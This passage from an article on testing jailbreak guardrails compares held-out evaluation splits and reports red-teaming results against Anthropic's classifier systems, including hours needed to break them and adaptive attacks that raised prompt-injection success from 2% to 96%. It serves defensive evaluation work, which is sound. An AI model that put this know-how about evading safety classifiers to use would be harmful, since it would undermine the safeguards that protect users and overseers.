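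The automated test's score is probably a little high, because Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible, within limits on false alarms, in the same collection of jailbreaks they used for the test.

The other weakness is that the split may not have given the classifier that reads answers anything new. The researchers point out that they held out ways of altering prompts, which this classifier never reads. It did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones, and the researchers suspect that some of the unfamiliar attacks garbled the model's answers and made them look more suspicious. A developer therefore has to hold out something that changes the text the guardrail reads. For a guardrail on answers, that could mean holding out ways of disguising an answer.

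Anthropic has kept testing later versions with paid red-teamers. Cunningham and colleagues record a serious vulnerability when a single attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
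| The same in two stages, to save computation | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

A fourth system, which adds probes, had the lowest rate over more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from it. The trend is encouraging, but the counts are tiny. Even if the first two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the second about a quarter of the time.

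Red-teamers needed longer to break the second system. They found four attacks that got the first system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and each took an average of 27 hours. They found one such attack on the second system, and it took 100 hours. These times are the red-teamers' own estimates, and a single attack is weak evidence, but hours of effort are closer to what an operator wants to know than a percentage measured on stored prompts.

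*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attackers broke defences that had passed fixed tests, in one case raising the success rate of prompt injections from 2% to 96%. A held-out score therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how often adaptive attackers will succeed.

### The five splits compared

When attackers don't adapt, the choice of split depends on what the operator expects to change. The table's last column rates how well existing evidence supports using each split to forecast performance on new attacks. No rating is high, because none of the splits has been back-tested.

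| Split | Future it forecasts | Leak it closes | Leaks it leaves | Data it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Prompts from a new source, in a new format | Source shortcuts | Exploits and payloads that several datasets share | Many datasets, preferably with both attacks and harmless prompts | Moderate: large measured gaps, though about half the attacks are prompt injections |
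| Family | A technique unlike any in training | Familiar tricks | Shared payloads, sources and authors | A family label for every attack | Moderate: several studies, with gaps from almost nothing to almost everything |
| Transformation | A new encoding, language or rewriting | Familiar disguises | Shared exploits, and payloads unless also held out | Code that transforms attacks and harmless prompts alike | Moderate: clear drops in paired tests, but results for one disguise say little about another |
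| Date | Whatever attackers do next | Knowledge of later attacks | Old exploits still in use, source shortcuts | First-seen dates for exploits, and harmless prompts from the same period | Limited: the right target, but little dated jailbreak data since 2023 |
| Red-teamer | Attacks by strangers | Authors' habits | Exploits that people copy, shared tools | An identifier for every author | Weak: only from other kinds of text |

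A split by date is the first choice when attack dates are known, because its test attacks are a sample of those people used next. It still needs first-seen filtering. A split by family is the best supplement, since a given period may contain no new family. Developers who lack dates can combine a split by family with a split by dataset.

Operators can run the back-test themselves by recording each guardrail's score on every split today, keeping a frozen copy of each guardrail, and running the copies on new exploits as they turn up. This takes no training beyond what the splits already required, and the attacks are certain to be newer than the guardrails. Sangfor dealt with 15 new threats between April and June 2026, so a busy service could collect enough within a year to see which of its splits gave the best forecast. The operator should include new attacks from outside its own logs, such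 as those that users report or researchers publish, because an operator that searches only its logs will mostly find attacks that a guardrail already flags.
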